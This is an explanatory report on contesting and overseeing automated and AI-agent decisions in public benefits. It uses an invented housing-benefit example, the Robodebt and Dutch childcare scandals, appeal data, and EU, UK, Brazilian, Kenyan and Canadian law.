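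Some object that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The researchers reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. Others object that better training will make agents trustworthy enough to need no supervision. The researchers answer that this depends on future progress, which training on the approval of inattentive reviewers won't produce. However, the break-even calculation shows that as agents make fewer errors, constant checking by a mediocre reviewer becomes less useful and eventually harmful, even if the agents never become perfect. Occasional audits avoid this problem because an auditor can study a few cases properly without overruling the rest.

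### What might make review better

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies for developers and for the organisations that use agents. The table applies some of them to the invented benefit office.

| Remedy | At the benefit office |
|---|---|
| Record a view first | The caseworker works out the entitlement before seeing the agent's figure |
| Gate serious actions | The agent can't stop a payment until she has confirmed the evidence for it |
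| Review in batches | She sees one finished file with all its changes, not 20 separate requests |
| Plant known errors | Managers insert false cuts to see whether she catches them, and withdraw any she misses |
| Practise without AI | She assesses some claims from scratch each week |
| Limit fatigue | She takes breaks and alternates review with other work |
| Separate roles | Nobody who gains from faster approvals does the reviewing |

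Batch review would make the workload manageable because 500 renewals, at one minute per finished file, would take a little over eight hours. But a minute may be too short for a complicated file, so the city would probably have to let clear renewals go through and spend the time on cuts and stoppages.

Green mentions experimental studies in which people used an algorithm better after making a preliminary decision of their own. Having caseworkers record their view before they see the agent's figure prevents that figure from becoming their starting point, but it also means doing much of the work twice. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them less reliant on AI.

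Planted errors are especially useful because they measure the catch rate directly. Together with an audit of overrides, they would let the city estimate whether its reviewers are above or below the break-even point. The planted errors must resemble the agent's real ones, or they will measure the wrong skill. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use such monitoring to police staff, and that reviewers may learn to score well without reviewing any better.

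The researchers drew their list from work on automation, psychology and interface design, and did not test it as a package on agents. Most of the remedies help a caseworker pay closer attention to the file she already has. That may not be enough for the tenant with the lump sum of back pay, because even an attentive caseworker will misread the payslip unless she asks the tenant about it or the tenant has a way to tell her.

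## What makes an automated decision contestable in practice?

Even if the tenant with the lump sum of back pay has a formal right of appeal, a failure at any one of several steps can defeat her. She has to find out that her payment has stopped and why, tell someone about the back pay, keep her home while she waits, and reach a person who can overrule the agent. The city then has to repay what she lost and check whether the agent has misread other people's payslips.

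*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews research from 2016 to 2021 on how to let people challenge automated decisions. It identifies five features of a contestable system, such as explanations and requests for human review, and six working practices, such as monitoring after launch. The paper describes this framework as preliminary and had not yet tested it, so the framework is a guide to what a challenge requires but doesn't show that any design works. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that individuals should have a legal right to contest decisions, in addition to the system-wide measures, such as audits, that American proposals for regulating AI concentrate on.

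### Notice and reasons

Suppose the agent reads the large payslip overnight, finds that the tenant's income is over the limit and stops her payment. Before the rent is due, the city should send her a notice that clearly states that software stopped the payment and that she can object. The software's role matters because the agent may have made the same mistake with her neighbours. To notify her accurately, the city needs a log of each action the agent took, when it took it and whether a person approved it. The city also needs to know whether the notice arrived.

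Notice is hardest to give when the software has done nothing. Michigan's record-clearing software makes no decision about a conviction it skips, so nothing triggers a letter. The benefit office would have the same problem with a renewal that the agent never started, unless the office compared the renewals due each month with those the agent completed.

A letter with the reason "income too high" would explain the decision, but to dispute it the tenant needs the income figure, the payslip it came from and the rule the agent applied. Similarly, an applicant who learns that her risk score was 0.73 knows why she was rejected but can't check the score. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, calls this lack of supporting material "explanation without evidence" and thinks that researchers and lawmakers have neglected it.

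Alfrink and colleagues recommend that agencies record the inputs, the decision rules and the state of the model behind each outcome. Suppose the agent stops the payment in April, the supplier updates the model in May, and a reviewer runs the file again in June. If the new version renews the payment, the reviewer can't tell whether the old version made a mistake or the city has changed its rules. Even the same version may give a different answer the second time. The city therefore has to save a record of what the agent retrieved, calculated and did at the time, which would be more reliable than the agent's later account of its reasons.

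Stewart would also let people change the inputs to a decision and see whether the outcome changes, without showing them the software's inner workings. The tenant could replace the lump sum with her usual wage, see the payment return and know which payslip had caused the problem. A dishonest claimant could use the same tool to work out what income to declare, so in high-risk areas Stewart would give access only to licensed representatives. This restriction seems unnecessary for an income limit that is already public, but sensible for a fraud score.

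Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Challengers won 101 of the 109 resolved cases in which they had obtained at least some evidence of how the system behaved, and only one of the 11 in which they had none. Stewart warns that selection almost certainly explains much of this gap, since strong cases attract the lawyers who can get evidence. The gap may also be wider because of how the cases were coded. One person coded them all, and counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is more likely to be true of winners. In six cases against online platforms, challengers had full access and still lost, because American law shields platforms from that kind of claim.

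Publishing documents about a system doesn't give people the reasons for decisions about them. Canada's immigration department has published an impact assessment and a peer review of software that sorts visitor visa applications by risk. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The documents emphasised transparency and safeguards, while applicants inferred the likely reasons for decisions from one another's experiences. Reddit users may not be typical applicants, and their theories about the software may be wrong, but an assessment of the whole system would not have answered their questions about their own files.

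### Objecting without losing the rent

Kaminski and Urban distinguish two ways to create a right to object. A "contestation standard" gives people the right and leaves the details for later, whereas a "contestation rule" fixes details such as deadlines in advance. The city sets a standard if it promises only to "look again on request". To set a rule, it could give the tenant 30 days to object by phone or in writing, and itself ten working days to answer. A rule is easier for the tenant to use and harder for a busy office to neglect, though a rigid deadline can shut out someone who was in hospital when the letter came.

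They also distinguish rights that only provide a procedure from those that include specific grounds for winning. The difference could decide this tenant's case, because the agent applied the income limit as written. Without a ground such as "one-off payments of arrears do not count as monthly income", a reviewer could listen to her sympathetically and still uphold the decision. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends that people be able to raise any factor relevant to the legal test, even if the automated system left it out. For instance, if the law grants a disability benefit for "medical necessity", people should be able to prove it with evidence that isn't on the software's checklist.

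The effort of objecting falls on the person who has just lost money. Alfrink and colleagues suggest reducing that effort by letting people speak directly to a decision-maker or have someone else represent them. A ten-minute phone call might clear up the misunderstanding about the back pay, whereas a web form with a box for "change of income" might make it worse.

People still have to pay rent while they contest a decision, so it matters whether the process protects them in the meantime. Kaminski and Urban examine two processes that differ in this respect. The Fair Credit Billing Act protects Americans who dispute a credit card charge by letting them withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates. The notice-and-takedown system in US copyright law gives no such protection to people who post disputed material, because the website typically removes it first and they have to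 object to get it back.

After the Australian scandal described below, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agency not start or continue recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows it to. To apply the same rule to stopped payments, the benefit office would need software with a "hold" that pauses every later step, because restoring the payment helps less if the AI agent has already told the landlord that the tenant is no longer eligible.

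Suspending every disputed cut until it is reviewed costs the city money. If 100 tenants object, 60 of them turn out to be wrong and each review takes two months, the city will pay out $60,000 at $500 a month that it may never recover. With two-week reviews, it would pay out about $15,000. Continuing the payments therefore gives the city a reason to decide quickly. If the payments stopped during the review, the tenants would bear the cost of the city's delay and could do nothing to shorten it.

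### Review, remedy and repair

Alfrink and colleagues stress that a reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and more information than the system supplied. A caseworker who sees only the agent's summary of the file will probably agree with it, and one who needs a manager's permission to restore a payment may not bother. The reviewer should also have no stake in the result. Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which made thousands of false fraud findings. Huq notes in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* that the agency's revenue then rose from $3 million to $69 million, because state law imposes large penalties for fraud. An agency in that position has a financial reason to reject appeals.

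Alfrink and colleagues argue against handling challenges entirely by software, because a person who objects is owed a discussion of why the decision was right, and software can only explain how it was made. Language models can now discuss reasons, which weakens this argument, but a model that reviews its own decisions may repeat its mistakes. Software could still help by sorting objections or finding missing documents. Some proposals in the literature they review would also use a second, external system to check decisions and send disagreements to a person.

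If the tenant wins, restoring the payment is only part of the remedy. She may have paid a late fee on the rent, and the agent may have copied a fraud flag to other departments. The city can undo these effects only if it has a record of where the agent sent its result. Stewart counts a successful challenge that changes nothing as a separate kind of failure, such as when a credit bureau admits an error but doesn't correct the record.

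The last step is to find everyone else with the same problem. With good logs, the city could search for every payment that the agent stopped because of one payslip far above the tenant's usual wage. It could then reopen those cases without waiting for complaints. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) asks how one person's review would lead to systemic action, which almost never happened in Robodebt.

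### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services began piloting Robodebt in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. The software compared the income people had declared each fortnight with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures didn't match and the person gave no acceptable explanation, it spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, which was often the whole year.

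Suppose someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her employer reported $13,000 for the year. The software averaged this to $500 for each of the 26 fortnights, including those when she had earned nothing, and so calculated an overpayment that had never happened. Australian law based the benefit on actual fortnightly income, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply.

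The Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes how the department removed people from the process. Compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted each recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, the department planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, mostly online and with as little staff involvement as possible.

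Recipients now had to disprove the debt, but the department's notices did not explain how the debt was calculated. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. The department sent letters to old addresses and to online accounts that people no longer checked, and it deliberately left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients had made contact. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system. It could also add a 10% penalty.

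Some people nevertheless appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won. Tribunal members ruled that averaging could not, by itself, prove a debt. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases and didn't appeal against the rulings, but it went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other recipients had no easy way to learn about the rulings.

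Oversight of the whole scheme also failed. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, the social services department, which was responsible for welfare policy, gave him new legal advice supporting averaging. It provided the contrary 2014 advice only when pressed, with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman concluded that the system raised accurate debts, and ministers cited his report as proof that it was lawful. In August 2018, outside solicitors advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the department never had the draft finalised.

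The government stopped raising debts based on income averaging alone in November 2019, after two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another $1.751 billion in debts. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the court approved a further $475 million in compensation in June 2026, 11 years after the pilots.

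The Commission recommended giving anyone affected by an automated decision a clear path to review, and publishing the business rules and algorithms so that experts can examine them. It also recommended giving a body the power to audit automated decisions, and publishing tribunal rulings that have implications for policy. These measures would help the next person who wins a challenge expose a general fault, though the agency would still have to act on the ruling.

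### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. For years, it wrongly treated thousands of them as fraudsters and demanded repayment, often of tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Early official estimates were that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the authorities later recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

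Software played a part, but officials were involved throughout. From 2013, a risk model that used nationality as a factor selected applications for officials to check. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no explanation of why the model had given an application a high score. Elsewhere in the authority, fraud teams decided to stop payments to whole groups of parents because the parents used the same childminding agency.

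Officials also read the law as all-or-nothing. A parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs lost the entire year's allowance. If she had received €9,000 and could not account for €200 of her own contribution, she had to repay all €9,000.

Parents could object, and many did. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that the authority had stopped the allowances of 232 families without adequate evidence and then taken a long time to answer their objections. That year, a lawyer inside the authority wrote in a memo that it had treated parents in this group wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it. The courts read the law the same way as the authority, and the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The inquiry criticised parliament and the courts as well as ministers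 and officials.

A rule requiring a human in the loop would have changed little in the Dutch case, because humans were already involved. They did not know the reasons for the risk scores, and the rule they applied did not allow a proportionate decision. Parents were notified of decisions and could object and go before independent judges, but for years they had no ground on which they could win.

More human checking would probably have helped in Australia, since officers who contacted employers would have found many of the periods when people weren't working. But checking alone was not enough there either, because in a manual version of the scheme that the department ran in 2015, staff raised debts from the same tax data when recipients didn't reply. The loss of human checks helps to explain how Robodebt reached so many people, but not why it continued for years after the tribunal rulings,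 or why the Dutch authority's demands stood for so long when officials and judges were handling them. In both countries, people had to prove their innocence with old paperwork, and officials set aside advice from their own lawyers.

Two scandals show that limits on autonomy and rights to challenge decisions can fail separately. We can't infer from them how often automated or human-run systems go wrong, because both cases became famous for going wrong.

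### Who appeals and who wins

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover more than half of the people on Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, the insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of the denials that were appealed. KFF's figures don't separate denials by software from denials by staff, but they show that an appeals system can go largely unused even when most appeals succeed at least in part.

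We can't infer that four-fifths of the other 2.8 million denials were also wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and some win because their doctor sends a missing document. A random sample gives a better estimate of the error rate. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department reported on a sample of denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers had made in 2019. Its reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests for advance approval met Medicare's coverage rules. If that rate still held in 2023, insurers wrongly denied more than 400,000 requests, and we can't tell from the appeal figures how many of those patients appealed.

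People who appeal may also differ from those who don't. In *The Assessment Gap* (2022), the economists Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard studied appeals against property tax valuations in Cook County, Illinois. Minority homeowners were less likely to appeal, less likely to win if they did, and received smaller reductions when they won, so the appeals process widened a gap in tax bills even though it was open to everyone.

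### When appeals make things worse

Huq uses this kind of pattern to argue against individual appeals. In his Psyche essay, he discusses the exam grades that algorithms estimated for students in 2020, when the pandemic cancelled their tests. If mainly wealthy families appealed, including some whose children had rightly received low grades, flawed human reviewers might raise grades that were already correct. Total errors would rise, and poorer students would bear more of those that remained. Huq would prefer challenges to the system as a whole, through mandatory audits or an ombudsman.

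His point also applies to the benefit office. Suppose the agent cuts 1,000 payments, 100 of them wrongly. Only 20 of those 100 tenants appeal, and reviewers correct 16 of the cuts. Another 200 tenants, whose payments were rightly cut, appeal because they are confident or have help, and reviewers wrongly restore 50 of their payments. The appeals raise the number of errors from 100 to 134. The city would see that 66 of 220 appeals had succeeded and might think the process was working well.

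One option is to review every cut automatically, so that protection doesn't depend on who complains. Medicare Advantage does something similar at the second stage of appeal, where an insurer that upholds its own denial must send the case to an independent reviewer even if the patient doesn't ask. Another is to audit a random sample of cuts and fix the causes of the errors. The table assumes that reviewers are as accurate in an automatic review as in an appeal, catching 80% of wrongful cuts and wrongly reversing 25% of correct ones. It also assumes that 60 of the 100 wrongful cuts share one fault, which the auditors find and the city corrects for everyone. In the last column, a wrongful cut counts as five times as harmful as a payment wrongly restored.

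| Arrangement | Wrongful cuts left | Payments wrongly restored | Total errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 100 | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| Appeals by those who object | 84 | 50 | 134 | 470 |
| Automatic review of every cut | 20 | 225 | 245 | 325 |
| Audit that fixes the shared fault | 40 | 0 | 40 | 200 |

Huq is right that appeals increase the total number of errors in this example, and automatic review by the same mediocre reviewers adds even more. But both reduce the harm if we give more weight to a tenant's lost rent than to a payment the city should have stopped. His objection is stronger for grades than for most benefits. Students compete for university places, so mistakenly raising one student's grade can take a place from another. An undeserved housing payment costs the city money but doesn't directly take another tenant's benefit unless the fund is fixed.

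The audit does best in the table because many of the errors share a cause. If all 100 errors had different causes, it would correct only those in its sample. A tenant facing eviction also can't wait for an annual audit report. An audit can give false reassurance too, as the Ombudsman's examination of the whole Robodebt system did. An independent audit and an individual's appeal can each expose what the other misses, which is a good reason to have both, as Kaminski and Urban want.

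Collective challenges fall between the two. Alfrink and colleagues suggest publishing appeal cases so that people can compare their treatment and find others in the same position. Some faults are visible only in such comparisons. Stewart describes how the US employment regulator won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose hiring software had screened out older applicants. A single rejected applicant could hardly have proved this, but the pattern across applicants was clear. A tenants' association could look for such patterns in the benefit office's decisions if the city published its benefit cuts by household type and income source.

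### When AI writes the appeals

Many people don't appeal because it is hard work, but AI is making it easier. *The Moving Frontier* (2026) describes Hear Me Out, a tool that the National Justice Project launched in Australia in 2025. Users describe what happened in plain language, and the tool finds the right complaint body, out of more than 75 at launch, and helps them write the complaint. It also pools information from the complaints, with names removed, to look for patterns across institutions. Such a tool could help with both individual and collective appeals.

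AI help with appeals could also overwhelm the office that has to answer them. If it had raised the share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed from 11.7% to 50%, insurers would have had 1.6 million appeals to hear in 2023 instead of 374,000. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) use "agentic flooding" for cases where AI strains a public service by causing a surge in the number or complexity of requests. They searched for cases in 12 countries with the help of language models, checked the results by hand and found 84 potential cases in 11 of the countries.

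Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and outside sources such as news outlets did in the rest. Requests became more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. In nearly all cases, people used a language model to write the text and did everything else themselves. Caseloads rose by 55% in 2025 at some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, and the courts attributed this largely to AI-generated claims. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that these claimants had become more likely to win.

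The strain so far has been moderate, and their data can't show that AI caused the surges or how common such surges are. They included a case only if somebody had publicly blamed AI. Only 25 cases had figures over time, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT appeared. Officials may also notice AI-written text more readily than other causes of a backlog.

AI help can also mislead the people who use it. According to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), American courts have recognised that people without lawyers stand to gain the most from AI but are the least able to spot legal citations it has invented. They often lack access to the legal databases they would need to check them. Courts have responded with increasingly severe sanctions, which may deter careless filings but can also punish people who trusted the only help they could afford.

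The quickest way for a government to reduce a flood of claims is to make them harder to submit. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from sending comments to a public consultation. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work, but warn that they deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. A $50 appeal fee would take a tenth of our tenant's monthly benefit, while a landlord's lawyer would hardly notice it. Fees would therefore worsen the imbalance that worries Huq. They would also do little to shorten submissions, because someone who has paid can still submit 4,000 pages.

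The alternative is to increase the office's capacity by redesigning the service or using AI to process claims. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had introduced AI tools in response to 21 of the 84 surges, usually for a single step such as detecting forged medical certificates. They recommend that governments check now which services are most exposed, clarify which responses are legal, and connect the most exposed services to digital identity systems, which would let them limit claims per person. A strict limit could hurt a tenant whom the agent wrongs twice, and an identity check could shut out people without the right documents, so both would need exceptions.

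Redesign takes longer than charging a fee, but some changes are small. The benefit office could replace the blank page with a short form that shows the income figure and asks what is wrong with it. It could group objections to the same rule and decide them together. It could also have the agent ask about any unusually large payslip before stopping a payment, which would have spared the tenant with the back pay from having to appeal.

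## What defaults do existing laws set?

Whether the benefit office's agent may stop a payment without human involvement depends on the law where the office operates. Some laws prohibit fully automated decisions about people unless an exception applies, while others permit them if the organisation provides safeguards. Newer rules classify AI systems by how much harm they could do and set more requirements for the riskier ones. These approaches can overlap. A German city, for example, will eventually have to follow both a prohibition and risk-based requirements.

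### Prohibition with exceptions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs how organisations use personal data. Under Article 22, people have a "right not to be subject" to decisions made solely by automated means that change their legal position or affect them in a similarly serious way, such as a decision to end a tenant's housing benefit. An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

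When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't guarantee these rights when a law authorises the decision, and leaves the safeguards to that law. Our tenant has no contract with the benefit office, and her consent would hardly be free if refusing meant losing her rent money, so the office would need a law to authorise the decision. Her protection would then depend on the safeguards legislators put in that law. The GDPR's preamble recommends a right to human intervention in every case, but it isn't binding.

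The phrase "right not to be subject" left some doubt about whether Article 22 bans these decisions or only lets people object to them. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *SCHUFA* (2023) that Article 22 prohibits them in principle, even if the person never invokes it.

SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender rejected a woman's loan application after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

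The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice was also concerned that applicants would lack protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. They would have to ask the lender for an explanation it didn't have, while the agency that could explain the score wouldn't have to do so.

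The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign an automated decision, a weakness Green found in many restrictions on "solely" automated decisions. If a caseworker signs almost every cut the agent proposes, a court might treat the proposal as the decision. But *SCHUFA* concerned two separate organisations and a private contract, so it is unclear how far the reasoning extends to staff and software in one public office. The Court also didn't specify how much reliance is too much. A court would need to know what the caseworker checked as well as how often they agreed with the agent, because frequent agreement may only mean that the agent is accurate.

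*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what explanation people can demand for an automated decision. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated them a poor risk. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get the result from the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand them. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

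Our tenant could therefore ask whether she would have kept her benefit without the lump sum of back pay. A supplier that considers its method a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the supplier's interest against hers. National law cannot automatically deny access because a trade secret is involved.

#### Germany's rule on discretion

Germany shows how a country can use the exception for decisions authorised by law. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. An authority has discretion if the law lets it choose between outcomes, such as whether to waive a fee, so an official must make that choice even if a computer calculates the fee. An authority has a margin of judgment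 if courts will review its assessment only lightly, as with a candidate's performance in an exam.

Germany has a separate rule for social benefits, in section 31a of the tenth book of its Social Code. An authority may fully automate a benefit decision if there is no reason for an official to handle that case individually. It must also take account of relevant facts that the claimant supplies and the automated process would otherwise miss. If our tenant wrote "back pay" on her renewal form, the office couldn't lawfully ignore the note just because its software read only the payslip.

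Both provisions are easiest to apply to software that follows fixed rules. An agent built on a language model may have to interpret an ambiguous lease or an unusual payslip. Even where the law gives officials no discretion over the result, the agent is then making a judgment that nobody wrote into its code. The cautious approach would be to send ambiguous cases to an official.

### The EU's proposed change to Article 22

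In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. One would reword Article 22 to say that organisations may make solely automated decisions when one of the three exceptions applies. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objected that this turns "a prohibition with limited exceptions" into "a permission with conditions". AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, also criticised the move away from a general ban.

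A rule worded as "forbidden unless" logically permits the same decisions as one worded as "allowed only if". The wording matters when the scope of an exception is unclear, because courts usually interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

The proposal would also let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. A bank with enough staff to assess every loan application could therefore still automate all its loan decisions. EDRi warns that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as credit and employment, and that human intervention could become a formality.

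National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted part of this. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a 22 June draft, again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but keeps the Commission's broader reading of the contract exception. Under the draft, an organisation that can choose between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

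The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) describes changes concerning personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but none to Article 22. The agreed text has been public since 22 October (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). It supersedes the June draft, whose wording on Article 22 may no longer reflect the governments' position. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. The present Article 22 applies until the two adopt a law.

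The broader contract exception would make little difference to the benefit office, which relies on legal authority instead, but a change to the right of access could matter more. Under the June draft's preamble, a request for personal data would be abusive if someone made it deliberately to burden a public authority, and the authority could then charge a fee or refuse. If a tenants' association encouraged 300 members to request their files, the city might cite this wording to charge them or refuse, even though comparing files is one of the few ways to find a shared error.

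Workers have used the same right collectively. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of summaries from the German news site netzpolitik.org, notes that Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights as workers. It also describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

### Permission with safeguards

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU but has since changed the default. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. An organisation can now make most significant decisions about people solely by automated means without relying on one of the three exceptions. It must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

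The old prohibition still applies to decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation may automate those decisions only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law provides a basis and there is a substantial public interest. This could cover many welfare decisions. For example, if a disabled tenant qualifies for extra housing benefit, the agent may have to use health data to calculate her entitlement, and the office would then be subject to a default close to the EU's.

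Organisations still need an ordinary legal ground for using personal data, and they generally have to assess the risks before they automate significant decisions. Under the Act, the office therefore still needs some justification for using an agent, but it no longer has to show why this kind of decision should be exempt from a ban. Most of the tenant's new protections help her only after the decision has been made.

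The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its AI guidance that reviewers must be actively involved, and not just as a token gesture. They need the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and they should weigh it against all the available information and consider other relevant factors. In 2025, the regulator committed to producing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

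Under this guidance, a caseworker is meaningfully involved if they read the payslip, ask about the lump sum and can restore the payment, but probably not if they approve a list of 400 cuts in a morning. The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. They could use this power to give offices clear rules, but they could also use it to approve a weak form of review, which would remove many decisions from the safeguards.

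Brazil's 2018 data protection law also permits automated decisions, but Article 20 lets people request a review of decisions that are made solely by automated means and affect their interests. They can also ask for clear information about the criteria and procedures. The organisation can withhold trade secrets, but the data protection authority may then audit the system for discrimination.

The law doesn't require a person to carry out the review. The original text did, but the government removed that requirement, and in 2019 the president vetoed Congress's attempt to restore it. An organisation could therefore answer a complaint by running a second program. That might help if the second program used better data, but it would be almost useless to a tenant whose problem involves a fact that neither program collects.

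Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 is closer to the GDPR, with a prohibition and the same three exceptions. It adds a duty to notify people in writing of an automated decision as soon as reasonably practicable. They can then ask for reconsideration or a new decision that isn't solely automated. For someone who would otherwise learn of the decision when a rent payment fails, this duty could be more useful than a broader right to object.

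### Duties that rise with risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk, from banned practices, such as social scoring, to uses with little or no risk. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The benefit agent would be high-risk even if a caseworker signed off on every cut.

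The Act exempts some systems from its high-risk duties if they perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. An agent that converted payslips into a standard format might therefore be exempt, while one that predicted which tenants were likely to commit fraud could not be.

Three articles are especially important for human oversight:

- Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. They should also remain aware of automation bias.
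- Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system to make decisions about them or to help make them.
- Article 86 entitles a person adversely affected by certain high-risk systems to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

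None of these articles requires a person to approve each output. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context, so a city might comply by monitoring the agent and keeping a working off switch. Article 86 gives the tenant a right to an explanation but not to a new decision. For that, she must rely on the GDPR or ordinary administrative law. But Article 86 covers decisions that a caseworker signs after using the agent's output, which Article 22 of the GDPR often doesn't.

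These duties don't yet apply. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that developers need to show compliance weren't ready. The CADE Project's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* explains that the Commission suggested a delay of up to 16 months. Lawmakers adopted the change in the summer of 2026, and it has been in force since July. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including the benefit agent, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028.

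The 2024 Act gave suppliers and public authorities until August 2030 to make certain high-risk systems that were already in use comply with the rules. A city that buys its agent before the duties start could therefore have more time to comply than one that buys later.

Although the reform loosened some rules, Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that from December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

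#### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making addresses more directly whether a person must decide. The Treasury Board, which sets management rules for the federal government, introduced it in 2019 and has revised it several times. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before using one, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels.

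The system may make decisions without direct human involvement at Level I, where the expected effects are minor, brief and reversible, and at Level II, where they are moderate, short-term and likely to be reversible. A human must make the final decision at Level III, where the expected effects are serious and hard to reverse, and at Level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible. Departments must also give people an explanation and tell them what recourse they have, with stricter duties at higher levels.

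The directive thus permits automation where mistakes are small and easy to correct, and prohibits full automation where they are large or hard to correct. This fits the argument from irreversibility better than a single rule for every significant decision would. But the department fills in the questionnaire itself, so the tenant's protection depends on how candidly officials describe what could go wrong.

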